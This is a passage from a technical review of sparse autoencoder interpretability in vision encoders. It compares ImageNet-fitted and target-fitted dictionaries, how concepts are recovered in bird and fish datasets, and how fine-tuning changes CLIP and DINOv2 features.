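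In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measured how common such problems are. They fitted six kinds of SAE on CC3M, a set of captioned web images, using activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4. For five of the six, they built a hierarchy after training by linking a "parent" feature to a "child" if the parent is usually active when the child is. The sixth has a hierarchy built into its design. They then checked for several properties that a sensible hierarchy should have, such as that a child is more specific than its parent and that their activations grow stronger together.

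An ordinary Top-k SAE did reasonably well on the static properties. About a third of its features fitted into a hierarchy, child features were mostly more specific than their parents, and children of the same parent resembled one another. But even when parent and child were both active, stronger activation of the child often coincided with weaker activation of the parent, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The SAE with the built-in hierarchy did worst on meaning because its child features were often more abstract than their parents.

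These findings weaken Pach and colleagues' case. Their Matryoshka SAE nests dictionary sizes, and Grandien and colleagues found that SAEs of this type mostly learn abstract features, with no clear step from general to specific. Only the Matryoshka type that nests the number of active features produced deep hierarchies, with over 1,100 features at the third level or below. The two studies used different images and measures, so the conflict isn't direct. Still, a feature's position in a Matryoshka dictionary seems a poor substitute for checking which organisms it responds to.

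The examples from Grandien and colleagues also suggest where a feature hierarchy would differ from a biological one. In CLIP, a group of bird features included angels, presumably because of the wings, and a feature for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute the pool feature to CLIP's training on text. Common names of species could cause the same mistake. The American robin is a thrush and the European robin is not, but captions call both robins, so CLIP could place them closer together than their anatomy justifies.

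Coherence scores based on the similarity of image embeddings use no human labels. If the encoder hardly separates two sparrow species, a feature that responds to both would still score as highly coherent. For fine-grained data, the taxonomy that comes with the photographs is a better reference.

### Features that match no label

The fish dictionary has 16,384 features and FishVista has ten labels for body parts, so the test leaves out at least 16,374 features. Some of these may be noise. Others may respond to museum lighting, a ruler beside the specimen or the edge of the picture, which are real properties but of no use to a biologist studying fish. A few could correspond to traits that nobody thought to label.

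Stevens and colleagues are interested in SAEs mainly because they hope to find traits that no expert has catalogued. They treat known body parts as a trial run, where the right answers are available. They do not claim any new biological findings, and they acknowledge that relying on labels limits what they can say about unlabeled data. Success with known parts is encouraging, but it may not carry over to undiscovered traits. The parts in FishVista are large and obvious compared with a trait that generations of ichthyologists have overlooked, and the experiment found that rarer parts are harder to recover.

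The one-feature test can undervalue the most useful features. A feature that responds only to spiny dorsal fins might reach an average precision of just 0.4 for "dorsal fin", but it could be more useful to a taxonomist than a feature that finds every fin. Similarly, when ImageNet-fitted dictionaries are compared with CUB's attributes, a precise feature for a barred wing patch could score badly against a broad label such as "blue wing".

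To find out what an unmatched feature represents, a researcher could show an expert photographs that activate it to different degrees, without saying which are which, and ask for a rule that separates strong activations from weak ones. If the rule also sorts new photographs correctly, including some from a different museum, the feature probably tracks a trait of the fish. Researchers could test this procedure by hiding a known label, such as the adipose fin, from everyone involved. How often the experts rediscover it would roughly indicate how many unrecorded traits the search would miss.

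## Dictionaries fitted on ImageNet against dictionaries fitted on the target images

If a dictionary fitted on ImageNet has no feature for a dorsal fin, the cause may be ImageNet's photographs, the encoder, the number of features or the training method. To isolate the effect of the photographs, a researcher can fit two dictionaries to the same encoder, one on ImageNet and one on the target images, and test both on the target images. Stevens and colleagues' results on scenes and fish do not include this comparison.

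The two dictionaries are hard to match feature by feature because an SAE trained twice on the same images may learn different concepts, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. Existing comparisons instead evaluate each dictionary as a whole, on a task or a general metric.

### Choosing training photographs by their features

*Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of dictionary on bird photographs, though the paper is mainly about how to pick a small part of a training set so that a classifier trained on it does as well as possible. This Zhang is not the one behind OpenOOD.

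They start with a dictionary for a mid-sized DINOv3 encoder, fitted on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet. It is a Top-k SAE with Matryoshka nesting and 16,384 features, of which 32 are active on each patch. For every candidate photograph $i$ and feature $c$, they record the feature's highest strength on any patch, $x_i[c]$. A yellow leg that covers two patches can therefore count as much as a stretch of yellow sand. They then score a set of photographs $S$ by

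$$F(S) = \sum_c \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\Big)$$

Because of the logarithm, each further example of a common feature raises the score by less. Suppose the photographs chosen so far have a total strength of 99 for "branch" and 1 for "hand". A new photograph that adds 2 to "branch" raises the score by $\log(102/100) = 0.02$, while one that adds 2 to "hand" raises it by $\log(4/2) = 0.69$, which is 35 times as much. The procedure adds photographs one at a time, each time taking the one that raises the score most, until it reaches the budget.

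On its own, this rule likes oddities. A blurred photograph with a strange object in it may activate several rare features without teaching a classifier anything about birds. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give each photograph some credit for the features of similar ones:

$$\tilde{x}_i[c] = x_i[c] + \beta \sum_t a_{ti}\, x_t[c]$$

The sum runs over the photographs $t$ that have $i$ among their three nearest neighbours. $a_{ti}$ is the similarity of $t$ to $i$, scaled to limit how much each $t$ can contribute, and $\beta$ is 0.05 for birds. The selection then uses $\tilde{x}$ in place of $x$.

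This correction matters a lot when few photographs are selected. With 10% of NABirds, it raised the final classifier's accuracy from 37.9% to 42.9%. Ranking photographs only by their number of rare features gave 33.1%, below the 35.6% from random selection. So a feature that is rarely active on bird photographs is not necessarily a subtle field mark that a classifier needs.

The classifier is a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights and trains on the chosen photographs and their labels. The dictionary is not used after the photographs are chosen.

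### Swapping the dictionary

To see whether the dictionary's source matters, Zhang and colleagues fitted new SAEs on the target datasets NABirds and Waterbirds and repeated the selection. Waterbirds contains images of waterbirds and landbirds, usually against a matching background. A classifier that looks for water can do well on most of these images but will fail on a duck in a forest. Worst-group accuracy measures this failure as the accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that the classifier handles worst.

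The table gives the results in per cent, along with two controls from the same paper. "No dictionary" means the selection used DINOv3's own activations instead of SAE features.

| Test | Photographs used | Random choice | No dictionary | Target-fitted | ImageNet-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, accuracy | 10% | 35.6 | 34.9 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| NABirds, accuracy | 30% | 64.9 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
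| NABirds, accuracy | 50% | 73.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 10% | 52.3 | 68.0 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 30% | 67.5 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 77.9 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 50% | 68.8 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the concept space "transfers well across datasets" and that nobody needs to fit a new SAE for each selection task. Reusing an SAE is reasonable for datasets like these two, but whether the concepts themselves transfer is a separate question.

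The 10% row for NABirds is the most informative. The full training set has 23,929 photographs in 555 categories, so 10% leaves about four per category, and the choice of photographs matters. Selecting them by DINOv3's own activations does no better than random selection, while selecting with either dictionary adds more than seven points. The ImageNet-fitted features evidently divide bird photographs into useful groups, and fitting the SAE on birds does not improve on them.

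At larger budgets, two dictionaries with very different contents could easily tie, because the test has little room to show a difference. With half of the photographs, the ImageNet-fitted dictionary is 1.9 points ahead of random choice and 0.3 points ahead of using no dictionary.

### Why the two dictionaries could tie

The selection rule does not depend on what the features mean. If a feature that responds to blue feathers on ImageNet responded to blue sky on NABirds, the rule would still use it to pick out one more kind of photograph to include, and this might even help. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether features respond to the same things on both datasets.

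It is also weak evidence about coverage, because the ResNet-50 learns the species from the photographs and their labels. Even if the dictionary has no feature for the rust-coloured patches that separate a Siberian jay from a Sichuan jay, the classifier can still learn the difference as long as the selection includes varied photographs of both birds. The fitting images did matter in Chatzoudis and colleagues' experiment, which used SAE features to change CLIP's activations directly. The SAE fitted on birds raised accuracy on CUB, and the one fitted on a mixture of datasets lowered it.

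An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that a feature can help classify birds without describing them. An ImageNet-fitted feature for human hands is active on only 160 of the NABirds training photographs, spread over 108 categories. A random 10% of the dataset included 20 of these photographs, whereas their method kept 60. Accuracy on test photographs where the feature was strong rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. These percentages match 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35, so the sample may be small. Zhang and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on photographs of hands with many kinds of birds is less likely to make errors when a hand appears.

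The hand feature seems to mean the same thing in both datasets, which is some evidence of consistency. But hands are common in ImageNet, where people hold up fish and tools, so an ImageNet-fitted dictionary should do well on them. Similarly, features for water and land are useful on Waterbirds. When Zhang and colleagues chose photographs at random but matched their method's mix of birds and backgrounds, worst-group accuracy at 10% rose from 52.3% to 63.7%, about what the target-fitted dictionary achieved.

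The choice of encoder also has little effect on the results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection with features from five encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and average accuracy on NABirds over the three budgets stayed between 60.8% and 62.0%. The target-fitted and ImageNet-fitted dictionaries average 61.6% and 61.8%. Because replacing the whole encoder changes accuracy by at most 1.2 points, the 0.2-point difference between the dictionaries is poor evidence that they contain the same concepts.

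The lead of the ImageNet-fitted dictionary on Waterbirds also calls for caution. At 10%, this dictionary scores 5.2 points higher than the target-fitted one, but its score varies between 62.8% and 71.5% with the number of neighbours in the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues report these tuning experiments with the ImageNet-fitted dictionary, so the settings may suit it better than the target-fitted one.

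The two dictionaries probably also learned from very different amounts of data. At 196 patches per photograph, the 23,929 photographs in the NABirds training set would supply about 4.7 million distinct patches, about a twentieth of the 100 million from ImageNet. A target-fitted dictionary might gain from more relevant photographs and lose about as much from having fewer of them. Fitting another SAE on the same number of ImageNet photographs would separate these effects. The tie is still useful to someone with a small collection of rare beetle photographs, because those are all they have for fitting a target dictionary.

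A better test would classify images using the dictionary's features. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures CLIP's zero-shot accuracy using only its top SAE features on 11 datasets, including flowers, pet breeds and aircraft. But the experiment was designed to compare SAE designs and fitted every dictionary on ImageNet, so it doesn't include dictionaries fitted on the target images.

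### Coherent features on Open Images

Another way to compare dictionaries is to measure how coherent their features are. Pach and colleagues, who also related SAE features to the tree of life, introduced the monosemanticity score for this. It is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

To compute it for feature $j$, first rescale the feature's strengths over all test images so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled strength on image $i$ $\tilde{z}_i$. Then take every pair of images, measure the cosine similarity $s_{ii'}$ of their embeddings, and average these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which the feature is strong on both images:

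$$MS_j = \frac{\sum_{i<i'} \tilde{z}_i\,\tilde{z}_{i'}\,s_{ii'}}{\sum_{i<i'} \tilde{z}_i\,\tilde{z}_{i'}}$$

Suppose a feature has rescaled strengths of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of jays and 0.1 on a picture of a lorry. The jays have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the lorry. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 0.2}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08} = 0.77$$

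The score needs no labels and, unlike a gallery of top images, takes weak activations into account. But its scale depends on the dataset. Ignoring the rescaling, a feature that is equally strong on every image gets a score equal to the average similarity of all image pairs. In a collection that contains only sparrows, this average would be high, so even a useless feature would look coherent. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed on the same test images with the same encoder.

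Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, used the score to test how well dictionaries transfer between ImageNet and Open Images, a large and varied collection of photographs. They fitted Top-k SAEs with 8,192 features to the whole-image vectors of CLIP and SigLIP2, which both learned from images and text, and of a vision transformer trained on labels. They tested each dictionary on both collections. The table shows results for their ordinary SAEs with 32 active features. $R^2$ measures reconstruction as one minus the normalised error $E$, so higher is better.

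| Encoder | Test images | Score, ImageNet-fitted | Score, Open Images-fitted | $R^2$, ImageNet-fitted | $R^2$, Open Images-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Open Images | 0.464 | 0.416 | 0.694 | 0.700 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.670 |
| SigLIP2 | Open Images | 0.564 | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.685 |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.530 | 0.774 | 0.628 |
| Transformer trained on labels | Open Images | 0.261 | 0.189 | 0.632 | 0.659 |
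| Transformer trained on labels | ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.184 | 0.776 | 0.678 |

On Open Images, the ImageNet-fitted dictionaries have more coherent features than the ones fitted on Open Images itself. This is true in all nine comparisons, including those with 64 and 128 active features. The ImageNet-fitted dictionaries reconstruct Open Images almost as well, losing at most 0.027 in $R^2$, and in three comparisons they do slightly better.

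The loss is much larger in the opposite direction. On ImageNet, dictionaries fitted on Open Images lose between 0.08 and 0.15 in $R^2$ and have less coherent features in all nine comparisons. For CLIP with 32 active features, the reconstruction error rises by almost half, from 0.225 to 0.330.

Part of the asymmetry may come from the number of images. Jacquier and colleagues used about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet and 507,000 from Open Images, and trained for 50 passes over each set, so the ImageNet-fitted SAEs also had about 2.5 times as many training steps. The asymmetry may also arise because ImageNet makes finer distinctions in some areas. A dictionary fitted on a general collection such as Open Images may have a few features for dogs, which would be enough for most photographs of dogs but not for ImageNet's 120 breeds. If this explains the asymmetry, moving from Open Images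 to ImageNet is the better analogy for moving from ImageNet to birds, and the results are less encouraging than they first appear.

Jacquier and colleagues ran these experiments to test whether two penalties they had added to the training of a Top-k SAE still improved its features on new data. The experiments were not designed to find out how dictionaries transfer, and Open Images is not a fine-grained dataset. One penalty reduces the strengths of features that just miss the top $k$. With this penalty, the score of ImageNet-fitted features on Open Images rose in all nine comparisons (for CLIP with 32 active features, from 0.464 to 0.484). Jacquier and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the penalties reduce the drop in performance from moving to another dataset.

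A feature that scores high in both collections may also respond to different things in each. Stevens and colleagues' "Brazil" feature, which turned out to respond to lamps on ImageNet, could score well on both sets of pictures because the score only compares pictures within the same set. Comparing each ImageNet image with each bird photograph, and weighting the similarities in the same way, would reveal such a change of meaning. The result would still need a baseline, since two photographs of the same property may be less similar across datasets just because their styles differ.

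### The same classes in new styles

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested ImageNet-fitted dictionaries on changes of style. They trained linear probes to recognise the ImageNet classes from either an encoder's whole-image vectors or the SAE features of those vectors. They then tested the probes on four other datasets with ImageNet labels: new photographs (ImageNet-V2), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong (ImageNet-A), and artworks such as paintings and cartoons (ImageNet-R). The table shows how much higher or lower accuracy was with the SAE features than with the encoder's vectors, in percentage points.

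| Encoder | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Hard photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues are too generous in concluding that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation, since accuracy fell in seven of the 12 tests on new data. The largest change in the table is a fall of 8.8 points on artworks. Olson and colleagues suggest that the ResNet did badly because it was trained only on ImageNet, which left it with less general activations. They also note that more tuning might improve the probes that don't use an SAE.

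The results for DINOv2 and CLIP show that a dictionary fitted on ImageNet can keep most of the information about ImageNet classes when the style changes. But the classes stay the same, so the test includes none of the details that an SAE fitted on ImageNet is unlikely to learn features for. For example, the dictionary is tested on paintings of goldfish after being fitted on hundreds of photographs of them.

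iNaturalist appears in the same study, but only in a measurement of reconstruction error. The images come from Huang and Li's set of plants, and the plots average their error with those of other datasets. Olson and colleagues found that the ResNet's activations were so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them became trivial. Yet the ResNet is the encoder whose SAE features lost accuracy on every dataset, so easy reconstruction did not mean that the features kept what a classifier needed.

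### What a good reconstruction can hide

To see why, suppose two equally common species differ only slightly, with one at $+0.05$ along some axis of the activations and the other at $-0.05$. Everything else that varies between the photographs, such as pose, lighting and background, lies at right angles to this axis and has a total variance of 1.

The species difference contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the variance. A dictionary that reproduces everything else perfectly but has no feature for this axis therefore has a normalised error of

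$$E = \frac{0.0025}{1 + 0.0025} \approx 0.0025$$

This SAE explains 99.75% of the variance, which is excellent by the usual standards. A probe on the original activations identifies the species every time, because the sign along one axis determines the species. The SAE loses that axis, so a probe on its features is right half of the time, which is no better than guessing. If individual birds also varied along the axis with a standard deviation of 0.05, a probe on the original activations could reach 84% accuracy, and the reconstruction error from losing the axis would still be only about 0.005.

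SAE training would favor dropping such an axis. If the remaining variance of 1 were spread evenly over 100 directions, each would account for 0.01, four times as much as the species difference. A Top-k SAE with 32 active latents per activation would use them to represent pose and background first.

Zhang and colleagues report a normalised error of 0.26 for their dictionary on ImageNet, so it misses as much variance as about a hundred such species axes would have together. Sharma's SAE explains 99.78% of the variance in held-out aircraft activations, which Sharma takes to mean that it preserves most of the information. But the missing 0.22% could include a difference of ±0.047 between two aircraft models, almost as large as the one between the two species.

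In this example, the part of the activation that the SAE misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is exactly $\pm 0.05$ along the species axis, so a probe trained on $e$ alone would identify the species every time. A researcher could test whether this happens on NABirds by training separate probes on the original activations, the reconstructions and $e$, for both the ImageNet-fitted and the target-fitted dictionary. If the probe on $e$ could separate two sparrow species only with the ImageNet-fitted dictionary, the fitting images would be the likely reason the SAE missed the difference between them.

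Zhang and colleagues replace DINOv3's patch activations on ImageNet with the SAE's reconstructions, pass them through the rest of the encoder, and find that a fixed ImageNet probe loses about six percentage points of accuracy. Repeating this with a probe for bird species, using first the dictionary fitted on ImageNet and then the one fitted on the target images, would show how much species information each dictionary loses, which their selection test cannot show.

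## How concepts change when a model is fine-tuned on species

Lim and colleagues took CLIP's stable features on flowers as a sign that CLIP already had the concepts it needed. Fine-tuning on species, which changes the encoder's own weights, allows a similar test. If the encoder's concepts change only slightly, that would suggest it already had the ones it needed, while new concepts would suggest that some were missing.

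Both parts of this inference can fail. If the researcher's list of concepts includes "bird" but not "eye-ring", the researcher can miss a feature's change from one to the other. Training can also change features that already worked for the new task, because the usual loss rewards correct labels and has no term for keeping old features.

### Word labels for single units

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, compared vision transformers before and after fine-tuning on CUB. They labelled single units instead of SAE features, using a tool called CLIP-Dissect, which works as follows:

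1. Run 113,305 pictures through the encoder and record how strongly each unit responds. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and from Broden, a collection of textures, objects and scenes.
2. Use CLIP to score how well each of the 20,000 most common English words matches each picture.
3. Give each unit the word $c$ with the highest score

$$\log \mathbb{E}[p(c \mid B)] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

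Here $B$ is the set of pictures that activate the unit most strongly. The second term lowers the score of words that fit almost any picture.

Dorszewski and colleagues examined 768 units in each of the encoders' 12 layers and kept only those that scored above their layer's average, roughly 310 to 330 per layer. Across all the models, the remaining units received only 1,450 different words. They sorted the words into nine categories, including 45 colours, 74 textures and materials, 449 objects and machines, and 254 natural elements and organisms.

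Colours dominate the first layer and have almost disappeared by the last. In one transformer, 19 first-layer units have the label "green". Textures are most common in the early and middle layers, and objects and organisms in the late ones. The number of different words in the labels roughly doubles from the early layers to the late ones. A bird feature is therefore more likely to appear in a late layer, and fine-tuning on birds should have its clearest effect there.

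Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers on the CUB bird dataset. DINOv2 reached 87% accuracy, a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K labels reached 84%, and CLIP reached 80%. CLIP gained many units for natural elements and organisms in its late layers. The other two hardly changed in this category, and DINOv2 changed only marginally overall. The researchers plot these changes for each encoder but give no numbers. They suggest that DINOv2 and the supervised transformer were already fairly good at telling birds apart, so CLIP had to adapt more.

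Two details support this explanation. DINOv2 and CLIP were trained with the same learning rate, so a higher rate doesn't explain CLIP's larger change. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 on microscope images of blood cells, its labels moved strongly towards colours and textures, so the method can detect a change in DINOv2 if it is large enough.

But the word list is very coarse for birds. The examples given for its organism category are "elephant", "mushroom" and "plant". A unit that changes from responding to birds in general to responding to the black necklace of a Canada warbler would probably stay in this category, and might well keep the label "bird". The pictures are also a poor match. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of its 59 bird classes, so its birds make up about 2,950 of the 113,305 pictures. If a unit responds to a field mark that none of these birds has, the pictures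 that activate it most won't show that mark.

The number of different words can fall even when a model learns finer distinctions. Averaged over the three transformers, this number fell in the late layers after fine-tuning. Suppose ten units with ten different labels each come to detect a different family of birds. If "bird" is the best available word for all ten, the count falls by nine, although the model now distinguishes more kinds of birds.

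### Recognising birds from their field marks

Field guides contain the vocabulary missing from this word list. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) used a language model to extract lists of visible attributes from species descriptions on All About Birds, a Cornell Lab of Ornithology site. The Kentucky warbler's list includes olive-green upperparts, a black crown, yellow spectacles and the absence of wing bars. They made similar lists for 130 butterfly classes from another public species guide. For the ImageNet classes, a language model wrote the lists without a source text.

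They fine-tuned six encoders on ImageNet, CUB or NABirds. Two were OpenAI's CLIP models, and the other four, from the DFN and MetaCLIP families, had also learned from captioned web images. They then measured how often a model matched a photograph with the correct text in three kinds of test:

- The name test uses texts such as "a photo of a Kentucky Warbler".
- The description test uses "a bird with" followed by the attributes, without the name.
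- The single-attribute test offers the correct description and a copy with one attribute changed, so guessing gives 50%.

Before fine-tuning, the strongest encoder, DFN5B, named 88.8% of the birds in CUB correctly but chose the right description for only 34.4%. Some of this gap may arise because a short description can fit several species. Still, the name score alone would be a misleading measure of how well the model connects pictures with field marks.

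Onda and colleagues also varied the text used for training. The simplest version contained only names, and another put the name and the attributes in one sentence. A third kept them in separate segments and prevented the model from using the name when it encoded the attribute words. The last version did the same, but also removed the name's direct contribution to the combined text vector in half the cases. All tests used ordinary text.

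The table shows the description test results after training on ImageNet, as percentages averaged over the six encoders. The NABirds column covers 348 classes that are not in CUB.

| Training text | ImageNet | CUB | NABirds | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.1 | 24.2 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Names only | 32.6 | 21.3 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Names and attributes together | 27.1 | 16.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
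| Names and attributes separate | 36.3 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Separate, name often removed | 42.3 | 23.7 | 8.0 | 5.7 |

The last version raised the ImageNet score by 13 points, but every version scored below the starting point on both bird datasets. On average, then, learning to match ImageNet objects with their attributes did not help the models match birds with theirs. Results varied a lot between encoders. On CUB, DFN5B fell from 34.4% to 20.7% with names only, while one MetaCLIP encoder rose from 23.9% to 27.2% with the last version.

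For each of the 24 runs, the table shows the checkpoint that scored highest on ImageNet names, which was always the last one. Many models had scored higher on birds and butterflies earlier in training. The best score came before the end of training in 65 of the 72 combinations of encoder, training text and dataset, and in 54 of those 65, the score then fell by more than half a percentage point. Onda and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can add abilities and later remove them.

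The early gains were small, though, averaging 2.3 points on CUB, 0.7 on NABirds and 0.6 on butterflies with the last version. These figures use whichever of 11 checkpoints scored best on the test itself, which favours lucky checkpoints. Onda and colleagues report that testing the same ImageNet checkpoint twice can give results about 0.2 points apart, and advise caution with differences below about half a point.

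### Training on one set of birds and testing on another

Training directly on birds had a clearer effect. For DFN5B, the next table compares the best description score during training on CUB with the score at the checkpoint that was best at naming CUB birds, which a user would normally keep. The model started at about 34.4% on CUB and 13.9% on the NABirds classes that CUB lacks.

| Training text | CUB, best | CUB, kept | NABirds, best | NABirds, kept |
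|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35.2 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 13.7 |
| Names and attributes together | 38.9 | 35.8 | 16.4 | 15.1 |
| Names and attributes separate | 40.4 | 40.4 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Separate, name often removed | 46.6 | 46.3 | 17.7 | 14.5 |

The last version gained 12 points on CUB, but less than one point of improvement on the new birds remained at the kept checkpoint. Each CUB species has a fixed list of attributes, so a model can learn to associate the whole list with the species. It would then do well on CUB without becoming much better at recognising an attribute such as a black crown. Descriptions of birds outside the training set are a fairer test of whether it has learned the attributes themselves.

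The single-attribute test makes this shortcut harder to use because the two descriptions are nearly identical. The results are percentages, averaged over all six encoders, and cover both directions of transfer. "New" means the class was not in the fine-tuning dataset.

| Training text | CUB to CUB | CUB to new NABirds | NABirds to NABirds | NABirds to new CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.7 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
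| Names only | 70.2 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| Names and attributes together | 70.4 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Names and attributes separate | 72.2 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| Separate, name often removed | 74.0 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 70.5 |

Training on species names alone barely changed how well the models judged single attributes of CUB birds, and when the training was on NABirds, they did slightly worse. Species labels therefore seem to be a weak way to teach field marks. Training with separate attributes worked better, but when names were often removed, the gain on new birds was only about 1.2 points in either direction.

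The encoder's starting point also matters. After training on NABirds with the last version, DFN5B fell from 74.7% to 69.1% on new CUB birds, while the larger OpenAI model rose from 66.7% to 72.4%. This is roughly what we would expect if DFN5B already represented these attributes well and had more room to get worse. But each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

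Fine-tuning on CUB also made DFN5B rely less on attributes when the text included a name. Onda and colleagues gave it texts with both a name and attributes, then replaced the attributes with those of another bird. This lowered accuracy on CUB by 9.8 points before fine-tuning, 1.0 point after fine-tuning on names only, and 3.1 points after fine-tuning with the name often removed. Replacing the name reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every case.

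Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on species outside CUB, too. With the correct name and attributes, DFN5B identified 82.8% of the new NABirds photographs before fine-tuning and between 73.0% and 79.0% afterwards, depending on the training text. The two models kept after 20 and 25 epochs (passes through the training set) lost less accuracy than the two kept after 40 and 60, so the length of training may explain much of the difference between them.

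The description score depends on the text encoder as well as the image encoder, so it can fall even if the image encoder still represents a field mark. In one run they examined closely, Onda and colleagues found that the image activations still largely separated the classes after the score had fallen. They interpret the loss as a weaker connection between pictures and words. In that case, a probe trained on photographs could still find the species, but searching for "a bird with a black crown" would work less well.

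### Keeping old features during fine-tuning

If long training damages useful features, penalizing changes to them should help. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tested this mainly by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. They fitted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the original encoder's whole-image vectors for ImageNet images, then used it to track what fine-tuning changed.

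After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE's normalised reconstruction error on ImageNet rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than replacing every activation with the average. Only 19% of the active features stayed the same. When a dictionary no longer reconstructs the activations, its features don't reliably show what the activations contain, and the encoder may still represent many of the old concepts along new directions. The measurement therefore can't establish Morelli and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts. An ImageNet-fitted dictionary may still become useless for studying birds once its encoder has been fine-tuned.

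Their method, SAE-FT, keeps the original SAE fixed during training and adds a penalty to the loss. If fine-tuning has changed a photograph's activation by $\Delta x$ and its feature strengths by $\Delta z$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1 \|\Delta x - W_{dec}\,\Delta z\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p} \sum_{k:\, z_k = 0} |z'_k|$$

where $p$ is the number of features, and $z_k$ and $z'_k$ are the strengths of feature $k$ before and after. The left term penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express, and the right term penalises features that were off for this photograph and are now on. Features that were already active can become stronger or weaker at little cost.

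They compared this with a simpler penalty, $\lambda\|\Delta x\|^2$, which discourages every change and uses no SAE. The last column shows the average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, including versions made up of sketches or artworks.

| Training | Reconstruction error | Features shared with the original | ImageNet (%) | Altered versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
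| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| Simple penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Preserving the original activations clearly helps, since both penalties improve accuracy on the altered versions by more than five points over ordinary fine-tuning. Preserving SAE features in particular adds almost nothing, and Morelli and colleagues call the gain over the simple penalty marginal. That gain also depends on the SAE, since halving or doubling the dictionary size without retuning the penalties made SAE-FT do worse than the simple penalty on all four altered versions.

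None of these tests requires telling similar species apart. The only dataset that Morelli and colleagues call fine-grained contains 47 kinds of texture. Accuracy after fine-tuning on it was 77.8% with ordinary training, 79.0% with the simple penalty and 79.2% with SAE-FT.

The only wildlife dataset is iWildCam, which contains camera-trap photographs. Its score, macro F1, accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and gives every class equal weight. On the out-of-distribution test set, ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6, the simple penalty 34.7 and SAE-FT 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three SAE-FT runs. This is the best evidence that preserving SAE features can help with animals. But that SAE was fitted on iWildCam's own training images, so the result provides little evidence about preserving features from an SAE fitted on ImageNet.

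Using an ImageNet-fitted dictionary could hinder training on species. Suppose that fine-tuning on jays changes an activation by $c$ along a direction for rust-coloured patches. If the dictionary has no feature for these patches and none of its other features responds, $\Delta z$ is zero and the left term of the penalty is $\lambda_1 c^2$. Strengthening an existing feature for blue feathers by the same amount would add almost nothing to the penalty. The method would therefore steer training towards distinctions the dictionary already contains and away from the rare details it is most likely to lack.

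### Encoder, training method and measuring tool

The studies seem to disagree about how much fine-tuning changes a model's concepts, but they used different encoders, training methods and measuring tools.

| Study | Encoder | Training | Measuring tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP | Added vectors, with all weights fixed | Most active features of an ImageNet-fitted SAE | Almost no new features on flowers |
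| Dorszewski and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised transformer | Fine-tuning on CUB | Common English words | Large in CLIP, marginal in DINOv2 |
| Onda and colleagues | Six encoders trained with captions | Fine-tuning on ImageNet or birds | Field-guide attributes | Gains mainly on the training classes |
| Morelli and colleagues | CLIP | Fine-tuning, mainly on ImageNet | SAE fitted before training | Large, unless a penalty prevents it |

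CLIP's features stayed stable on flowers but shifted substantially on birds. Much of this difference is probably due to the training method, since only the fine-tuning on CUB changed the encoder's weights.

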